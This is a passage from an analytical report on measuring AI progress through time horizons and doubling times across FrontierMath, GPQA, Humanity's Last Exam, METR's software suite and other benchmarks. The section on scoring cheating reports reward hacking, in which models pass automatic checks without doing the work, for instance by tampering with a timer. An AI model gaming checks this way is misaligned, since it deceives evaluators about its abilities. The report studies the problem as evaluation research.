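This does not refute Gowers's picture of proof search. The fits include only problems that a model solved in at least half of its attempts, so the hardest ones are missing. Holmes and Schmitt varied this threshold between 25% and 75% for the three strongest models, and b stayed below 1, but problems that a model never solved are excluded at any threshold. Models may also spend unnecessary tokens checking easy answers, which would flatten the curve even if they scaled no better on hard problems. Fast programming would have a similar effect.

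The other test was whether success rates fell exponentially as human time increased, as they would if the risk of error were constant. For each of 22 configurations, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by human time, split them into six groups and compared the average success rates with an exponential curve. The median fit was good (R² = 0.92, where 1 is perfect), and GPT-5.4's was nearly perfect at 0.994. GPT-5.1's was poor at 0.47, which they could not explain. Six points make a weak test, and they had to drop any group in which a model solved nothing, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

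They concluded that the models are limited on harder puzzles more by reliability than by the effort each success takes. They also found it odd that models could beat strong human solvers at most of these puzzles without having visibly accelerated mathematical research. They suggested that research often needs new definitions and tools, as well as weeks of sustained work. Benchmarks of research-level problems test more directly whether models can do research mathematics.

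### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems written by professional mathematicians. Most of the problems are in Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of exceptionally hard ones is in Tier 4. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so a model does not need to write a proof.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Original |
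| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The October record, reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem. The March score comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which also gives 50% for Tiers 1–3. The last two scores come from the software company Vellum's copy of OpenAI's results table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the top score to 98%.

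The two versions of the set are not directly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. A model gets no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong, so the errors may have lowered earlier scores, and part of the jump between March and June could come from the corrections and removals.

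OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, so its models may have had an advantage. However, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems of the corrected set. On 12 September the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the last problem no AI had managed, and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated. The tier, which had been almost impossible fourteen months earlier, was now almost useless for ranking the best models.

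This apparently very fast growth in scores cannot be converted into a doubling time because Epoch AI publishes only rough ranges for how long the problems take people. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, the hardest take days, and Epoch AI has said that Tier 4 problems can take weeks.

The success rate rose from 5% to 97.6%, which multiplied the odds of success by 760. If every problem took a person equally long, this would be about 11 doublings of the time horizon with METR's usual slope of 0.6, or one every 39 days. With a slope of 1.2, which is within the range on Project Euler, it would be one every 77 days. If the problems instead range from hours to weeks, the horizon also had to grow past the short ones and then the long ones, which would add more doublings.

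The top score is also fragile. One more wrong answer would have halved Astra's odds, which at a slope of 0.6 would have shortened its estimated horizon by more than one doubling. At that slope, odds of 40 to 1 also imply a horizon about 70 times the length of the problems. If each problem took a week, the horizon would be well over a working year, even though the test contained no task close to that length.

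Timing people would help, but researchers would first have to decide whom to time. A specialist may need only a day to solve a problem that another good mathematician could attempt only after months of reading. The same issue arose with METR's maintainers and contractors, and it is probably worse in mathematics because the subject has so many narrow branches.

### Problems nobody has solved

With Tier 4 saturated, attention has moved to open problems. Many come from Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of questions that vary widely in difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reported that in early 2026 a database of AI attempts at these problems showed success rates of 1 to 2%, mostly on easier ones. Companies announced more impressive solutions that year, usually without saying how many attempts had failed.

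*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on open Erdős problems under fixed conditions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of these problems, chose 68 of the 652 then open, all conjectures he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check a proof. It gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

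A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five:

| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost per solution | Machine hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405–1,384 | 27–84 |
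| 74 | Colouring of infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | $47–271 | 5–19 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154–249 | 8–17 |
| 548 | Trees inside larger graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 |
| 571 | Edge counts of graphs that avoid a pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving any. The main run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. These results show that Astra can solve some conjectures at this level, but not most of them at that budget.

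The Lean requirement may hide some of a model's mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier OpenAI result on Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

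Weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the model solved at least 372 of about 4,000 problems OpenAI posed, while Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the release as solutions and progress toward 372 problems. Only 127 came with machine-checked proofs. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts without such proofs. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is not comparable with the earlier 1 to 2%, because the problems differ and OpenAI has not published the list of failures.

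Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. The total includes results obtained with different methods and budgets, so it is not a score for any one model.

None of these results can go on a time-horizon chart, because an unsolved problem has no human completion time. METR's adjustment for human success rates also fails, because it would require dividing by a success rate of zero.

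The number of years a problem has been open is a poor substitute for the hours of work needed to solve it. Problem 1 dates from 1931, but nobody worked on it continuously for 95 years. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and forgotten, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. A specialist might have solved some of them in an afternoon. For a famous problem, the hours mathematicians have already spent would set a minimum, but nobody has recorded them.

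Even with such a count, it would be unclear when to start timing. OpenAI's model reportedly took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had been working on it for years and sensed that they were close, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The time needed would be enormous if counted from a blank page, but might have been fairly short if counted from the latest published results. It is also hard to say when such a task is finished, since the mathematicians NPR interviewed believe the 166-page proof is correct but have so far learned little from it.

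The solutions in OpenAI's October release took the equivalent of about three hours of its public models' reasoning on average, but this doesn't fill the gap because a time horizon is measured in human time. Times for people working without AI may also become scarcer. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

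One alternative is to use research problems that somebody has solved but not published. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project whose contributors supply such problems from their own work. In its second round, thirty expert referees graded proofs from four AI systems, and at least one proof received a passing grade for seven of the ten problems. If contributors recorded the hours they spent on each problem, researchers could place these problems on the same scale as software tasks. However, ten problems are too few to fit a trend, and the best models may already be able to solve most of them.

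## Graduate-level science questions

Unlike FrontierMath, GPQA records how long each question took the experts who checked it. In 2025, METR used these times to calculate a time horizon for science questions, but the result was already becoming unreliable because the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones.

### How researchers built GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark to study models' reasoning, reports how people scored. Other specialists who held or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for errors discovered later. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite having unrestricted web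 access and spending more than half an hour per question on average.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* reproduces a sample question that gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, the shorter of which is a billionth of a second, and asks which of four energy gaps would be wide enough to tell the states apart. A physicist who remembers that short-lived states have uncertain energies can divide a constant by the lifetime, get an uncertainty of less than a millionth of an electronvolt, and choose the only option larger than that. Someone who doesn't know the relation could spend half an hour looking for it.

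GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The original checkers therefore scored 100% on Diamond, and other experts would presumably score lower. The expert score for the full question set does not apply to Diamond, although Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports it for Diamond. Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a secondary source, gives 69.7% for PhD-level experts.

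### From 39% to 96%

| Date | Model | Score on GPQA Diamond | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | *Sanity Checks* |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | Google |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.4% | Epoch AI |

The scores from December to March come from There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, which collects companies' own figures. The October score comes from LLM Reference's *GPQA*.

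Nearly all of the rise came before 2026. Since December 2025 the top score has gained about three points, or six questions. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a score near 96% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and most of the recent differences could be chance. Scores for the same model also vary between testers. Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while *GPQA Diamond* from Vals AI, an independent tester, lists 95.45%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

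The test now barely separates models. In OpenAI's results table from September 2026, six models from three companies scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, came second.

### Why the doubling time became unreadable

In 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of two to six months for GPQA Diamond. It measured each question's length as the average time two experts spent on it, and used Epoch AI's results for each model on each question. Longer questions appeared to be much harder for GPT-4 Turbo, one of the weaker models, but length made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest. METR found that the effect of length on difficulty stayed about the same as models improved on LiveCodeBench, Mock AIME and its own suite, but shrank on GPQA Diamond as scores approached the top.

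A model's horizon can't be determined if its success rate hardly falls as questions get longer. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 96%. After a correction for guessing, it solves about 95% of the questions, or odds of about 18 to 1. If every question took half an hour, a slope of 0.6 would give a horizon of 14 hours. A slope of 0.25, the lowest METR accepted, would give about 1,450 hours, or almost nine months of full-time work. The test has no questions long enough to show which estimate is closer.

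METR did not determine why the slope fell. It suggested using item response theory to check whether errors in the answer key caused the unusually long horizon and low slope of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model.

Flawed questions could flatten the slope. A model that solves every sound question will still lose marks where the answer key is wrong or the wording is ambiguous. Such questions may be short or long, so the model's remaining errors would have little to do with length. However, GPT-6 Astra missed only about eight questions. If all eight were flawed, and the model matched the key by luck on a quarter of flawed questions, the test would contain about 11 flawed questions, or between 5% and 6% of the total. There could be more if the model had memorised wrong answers from its training data. The models that METR examined in 2025 missed more than eight questions, so flaws are unlikely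 to explain the whole change.

Another possible cause is the narrow range of question lengths, which makes the slope harder to measure as models improve. Suppose the true slope is 0.6, and the test has 50 questions that take 15 minutes and 50 that take an hour. A model with a half-hour horizon would score about 73% on the short questions and 52% on the long ones. That gap of 22 points has a standard error of about 9, so it would usually be visible. A model with an eight-hour horizon would score 96% and 89%, a gap of 7 points with a standard error of 5, which could easily disappear by chance. METR attributes the noise in its GPQA results to the small number of questions and their similar lengths. But noise alone should make some slopes too high and others too low, and would not make them decline as scores rise.

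The third possibility is that the questions depend more on what a model knows than on how many steps it can carry out. The blog From the New World argues that GPQA measures the retrieval of information beyond the reach of search engines. The non-experts' results give this some support, since they scored only nine points above guessing after half an hour with web access. On a question like the quantum example, an expert may spend the time recalling and checking one relation, which a model may have memorised. Human time would then be a poor predictor of whether the model fails. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, by contrast, describes the questions as demanding deep, multi-step reasoning.

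GPT-4 Turbo's results suggest that length, or something correlated with it, mattered for weaker models. These models may have lacked both the knowledge and the ability to apply it over several steps, while the best models of 2025 had enough of that ability for questions this short. Most of the remaining errors would then be failures of recall. This seems the most likely explanation, but 198 questions of similar length are too few to confirm it.

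### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, created *Humanity's Last Exam* as a harder replacement for tests on which models already scored above 90% (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects and come from nearly 1,000 contributors. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer.

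Contributors could submit a question only if a panel of leading models failed to answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers. This filter kept the first scores low by design. GPT-4o and o1, which were both on the panel, scored 2.7% and 8.0%. The best result in early 2025 was 13.4% on the text-only questions, by o3-mini, which was not on the panel. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

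By September 2026, OpenAI's table listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. Both models used tools, whereas Phan and colleagues asked each model only for an explanation, an answer and a confidence level. The increase since early 2025 therefore reflects both better models and access to tools.

Errors in the answer key probably keep the highest achievable score well below 100%. In an audit, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. If all the disputed answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score around 85%, so a score of 65% would be about 20 points below the maximum rather than 35. *ReThinker* (2026) puts human experts' average accuracy above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with this much disagreement.

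The exam has no doubling time because Phan and colleagues do not report how long people take to solve its questions. They give times only for reviewers, who needed an estimated three to five minutes per question and did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five.

Phan and colleagues do split the early scores by subject. These are percentages on the text-only questions:

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology and medicine |
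|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| o1 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| o3-mini | 18.6 | 15.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

o3-mini scored more than twice as high as o1 in mathematics and physics, but about the same in chemistry and biology. Physics questions may resemble mathematics more closely, since many require long calculations. But DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did worse in physics than in biology, so reasoning training did not favour physics in every case. The samples are also small. The chemistry scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions, so o1's lead over o3-mini in chemistry would be a single answer.

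The overall HLE score is not a good measure of progress in science, because mathematics makes up 45% of the text-only questions and biology and medicine only 10%, according to *ReThinker*. A newer version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. Separate scores for the two halves, along with data on how long people take to answer, could help test whether recall explains the weak slope on GPQA.

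### Research problems and workflows

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of research-level physics. Epoch AI describes its 71 challenges as unpublished problems modelled on entry-level research projects. More than 50 physicists wrote the challenges and divided them into about 190 smaller steps. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at 35.7%.

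That leaderboard reports how much each model costs and how long it takes, but gives no human times, so the scores cannot be converted into time horizons. The benchmark would suit the time-horizon method well if physicists recorded how long they spent on its problems, because the small steps and the complete projects should differ greatly in length, unlike GPQA's questions. A revised set has since come out, and Artificial Analysis lets models run code on it, so the new scores do not continue the original series.

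Terminal-Bench-Science tests whether models can carry out research workflows on a computer. According to Terminal-Bench, researchers at Stanford University lead the project, and its first release has 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. A model works through a text-based command line, and automatic tests check the result. GPT-6 Astra leads with 68.1% in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3%. Scores depend heavily on the set-up, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40% there but 52.6% in OpenAI's table. Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives no basis for a doubling time either, because it lists tokens and costs but no human completion times, and the leading scores are all from September 2026.

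OpenAI's table allows a rough comparison across fields, because it gives scores on several science tests for both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry, internal to OpenAI) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (computational research) | 22.4% | 64.6% |

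The scores in biology and chemistry rose by less than five points, although none was close to 100%. The score on Terminal-Bench-Science rose by 42 points, but this may reflect better computer skills more than better science. Astra also beat its predecessor on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a more general test of command-line work, by 57.9% to 37.3%. The table is therefore better evidence of a difference between kinds of task than between the sciences. GPQA's overall score cannot show a difference between the sciences either, and the best models now make too few errors on GPQA to compare its three subjects.

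Answering questions is a small part of scientific work. Scientists also choose what to study, design experiments, carry them out and work out why some fail. When the Terminal-Bench team asked scientists to contribute tasks, it argued that existing benchmarks test textbook knowledge or abstract abilities such as forming hypotheses, rather than complete computational workflows. The team was promoting its own alternative, but the criticism fits GPQA. Phan and colleagues similarly say that even a high score on their exam would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

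Terminal-Bench-Science comes closer to research, but covers only work that a scientist can do on a computer. Another new benchmark, FrontierPhysics, requires a model to review the literature, run simulations or analyses, and submit a manuscript with its results. Neither involves handling samples or instruments. METR's suite includes eight-hour research problems with measured human completion times, but they are in machine learning. To measure a comparable doubling time for laboratory science, scientists would have to record how long they spend on tasks ranging from minutes to weeks, and several generations of models would then have to attempt the same tasks.

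## Programming: the longest and best-measured series

Programming benchmarks have data on how long tasks take humans, which most science benchmarks lack. METR's software series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, further than any other series of time horizons. METR has revised the series twice since the original paper. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and in November it published an update with much longer tasks.

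### METR's horizons since GPT-4

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
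| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | – |

The rows up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January edition. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Between the two publications, METR corrected a modelling error that had made some recent horizons up to 20% too long, so the 2025 rows may be slightly high compared with the later ones.

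GPT-5's horizon is longer here than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR first published because the new tasks raised the estimate by 55%.

The series also has gaps, because METR does not test every leading model. In its list of updates up to May 2026, METR named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

### Three doubling times from one series

METR fitted its trend line over three periods, once with the original tasks and once with the new suite:

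| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two figures for the whole period agree partly because they share their earliest data points. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it reused their old horizons.

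Much of the difference between the last two rows comes from a slow stretch after GPT-4. GPT-4o came out 14 months later with a horizon of 5 minutes, up from 3.5, which is half a doubling. Over the next 18 months the best horizon rose from 5 minutes to 320, which is six doublings at about 93 days each. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the slow stretch, so it gives a shorter doubling time than one that starts in 2023.

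Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of period. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of one working month (167 hours). Models would reach that horizon in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, or in early 2028 if it doubles every 196 days.

METR's original paper compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. The exponential fitted best for models released up to March 2025. With the new suite, a single exponential fits the points since 2019 slightly less well. This is consistent with a speed-up around 2024, but the new edition has only 11 record-setting models, too few to say much about when the rate changed or whether it is still changing.

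Changing the tasks also changed the measured doubling time. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It removed or revised tasks mainly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could easily cheat on them. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower values for early models and higher ones for recent models made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same.

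METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall but does not claim that 131 days is a correction of the earlier 165.

METR also switched the software that runs the tests from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch explains little of the change. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria on the original tasks, but on the new tasks the two systems gave nearly the same horizons for all three models that METR ran on both. For example, o3's horizons were 116 and 119 minutes.

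### Why METR ran out of long tasks

Researchers can measure a model's time horizon precisely only if it succeeds at some tasks and fails at longer ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. Only 31 tasks in the January edition take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest.

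Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon. The confidence interval runs from 5 hours, which is below GPT-5.2's estimate and would mean no progress in two months, to 66 hours, which is 11 times that estimate. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

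A simplified example shows why the estimates become unstable. Suppose a suite has 31 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and the slope is 0.6. If a model solves 15 of them, solving one more lengthens its estimated horizon by 16%. If it solves 28, solving one more lengthens the horizon by 66%. A single ambiguous instruction or faulty test can therefore change the estimate four times as much for a strong model as for one that solves about half the tasks.

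In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR said the suite was nearly saturated and needed longer tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it could give little more than a lower limit on the model's time horizon. The table's last step, from 12 hours to at least 16, is therefore not evidence that growth slowed.

Long tasks take a lot of human work to time. If METR asked three professionals to attempt a 100-hour task, they would work 300 hours in total, more than a tenth of all the human working time that went into the original suite. Some of them would probably fail, and their hours would add nothing to the baseline.

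The 80% horizon reaches the ceiling later because it is several times shorter than the 50% horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, and METR's suite has many more tasks around that length than around 16 hours. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months (about 128 days) from METR's 80% horizons. This is close to the 131 days that METR found for 50% horizons since 2023, but longer than the 89 days it found since 2024.

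### How to score a model that cheats

Models sometimes pass a task's automatic check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that has to make a program run faster could tamper with the timer. METR has each model attempt each task six times, for roughly a thousand attempts in all. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in these attempts. Several people then review the suspicious ones and decide the final scores.

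Decisions about how to score cheating make little difference for a model that rarely cheats. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose results METR reported in June 2026, had a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. That gap is at least 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at 89 days per doubling.

Neither figure is a good estimate of what the model can do, and METR did not consider either robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting all these attempts as failures may make the horizon too short. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. The higher figure is also nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends almost entirely on extrapolation.

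The lack of long tasks makes this problem worse. A strong model fails only a few tasks, most of them long. If it cheats on those and cheating counts as success, the suite may contain no failures that limit its horizon. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the scoring rule also changes the measured growth rate, because counting cheating as failure would shorten the recent horizons most.

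### The November 2026 edition

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the new edition includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, though models were weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

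Second-hand summaries give a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the new edition. This figure is less certain than the January ones. It falls between METR's earlier figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so even if it is right, it would not clearly show that progress had sped up or slowed down.

Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but their human times are less certain. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates, and most of the long tasks in the January edition already had estimated times. Some such errors seem to affect the trend fairly little. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the horizons changed more.

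### SWE-bench Verified

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used programming benchmark of 2024 and 2025, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspected that annotators had underestimated how long the easiest fixes take.

Such an error shortens the measured doubling time. Suppose a weak model has a true horizon of 15 minutes, and a year later a strong one has a horizon of an hour. The horizon has doubled twice, or once every six months. If annotators guess that the 15-minute fixes take 5 minutes but are right about the one-hour fixes, the horizon seems to grow from 5 minutes to 60. This is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

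The error would have to be large to explain the whole gap between 70 and 143 days. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 143 days grows about 6-fold, and one that doubles every 70 days grows 37-fold. So the guesses for fixes that early models could do would have to be about six times too low relative to those for fixes that later models could do.

An error of this size is possible, because the annotators estimated times for an engineer who knew the code, and METR's contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than such engineers. But this explains the difference in doubling times only if the estimates were further off for easy fixes than for hard ones, since an equal slowdown on every fix would leave the doubling time unchanged. That seems plausible, because a newcomer needs time to learn a project's code even when the fix is a single line. Kwa and colleagues did not show, however, that this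 accounts for the entire difference.

Continuing the series cannot settle the question, because SWE-bench Verified no longer reliably tests the best models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, it examined 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark flawed.

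OpenAI's percentage corresponds to at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every issue correctly could fail all 82 and score only about 84%. To score higher, it would have to produce the specific solutions that the faulty tests require, which is easier for a model that has seen the original fixes. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, which made high scores hard to interpret.

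The 70-day estimate dates from early 2025, when the best models were further from this ceiling. The audit does not show that the estimate was wrong or help explain why the trend was faster than on METR's tasks.

### LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench avoids some of these issues. Its problems are recent, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions, and METR did not have to assume the slope. But METR's 2025 range for the doubling time, two to six months, is too wide to determine whether LiveCodeBench is closer to SWE-bench Verified (70 days) or to METR's own suite (143 days).

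The leaderboard starts with a weak model, Claude 3 Haiku, which adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the measured horizon doubled five times in 15 months, or once every three months. If the best model available at the start had twice Haiku's horizon, the true number of doublings would be four and the doubling time 3.75 months. If strong models are missing from the end of the period, the measured doubling time could instead be too long.

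Contest problems also require different skills from the other two sets of tasks. A contestant writes a short program from scratch, and the problem statement contains everything they need to know. On SWE-bench Verified, a model has to find the relevant part of a large project and change it without breaking anything else. Many of METR's longer tasks involve running experiments and correcting mistakes over several hours. Models could improve at different rates in these three kinds of work, but the estimates are too rough to show whether they have.

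### Security tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons for cybersecurity. Its tasks include finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. As with programming, an automatic check can usually confirm success.

The Institute's doubling times for these cybersecurity tasks are a matter of months, broadly similar to METR's for software. It also found that the best models of spring 2026 exceeded its earlier trend. These results are useful because they come from a separate organisation using different tasks. They are weaker evidence about whether progress is similar across domains, because security work overlaps heavily with programming and METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks.

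### Comparing programming with other fields

Even within one company's programming work, AI agents' success varies widely with the type of task. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents completed 79% of its researchers' tasks without help when the work was monitoring training runs, 35% when it was launching them, and 25% when it was writing code for the systems that run finished models.

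If all these tasks were equally long and the slope were 0.6, the horizon for monitoring would be 16 times the horizon for writing that code. That gap equals four doublings, or about a year of progress at METR's fastest rate, though this is a rough guide because monitoring tasks may be shorter. A benchmark's mix of tasks can therefore make programming look a year ahead of or behind another field. If the mix differs between easy and hard tasks, it can also affect the doubling time.

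In mathematics, Holmes and Schmitt found a doubling time of 75 days on Project Euler for models released between March 2025 and March 2026. METR's software series covers almost the same period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon grew from 1 hour to 12 in a little over 11 months, doubling about every 97 days.

On those numbers, mathematics seems to be improving faster than software, but the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6 alone is enough to reverse the order. The software doubling time was 149 days if the model's true horizon was 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, and 57 days if it was 66 hours.

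The same caution applies to GPQA Diamond, whose estimated doubling time of two to six months covers nearly all the estimates for programming. It does not apply to Tesla's driving software, whose horizon took about 20 months to double. That is three times as long as the slowest figure for METR's software tasks, and none of the choices of period, tasks or human times described here changes the programming figures by that much.

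## How much of the difference comes from measurement

Estimates of the doubling time in mathematics, science and code range from about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified to about six months at the slow end of METR's 2025 comparison. Several sources of error are large enough to produce that spread even if all three fields were improving at the same rate. Some errors multiply every time horizon by the same factor, which doesn't change the doubling time. Only errors that change the measured growth rate could make one field look faster than another.

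### The slope

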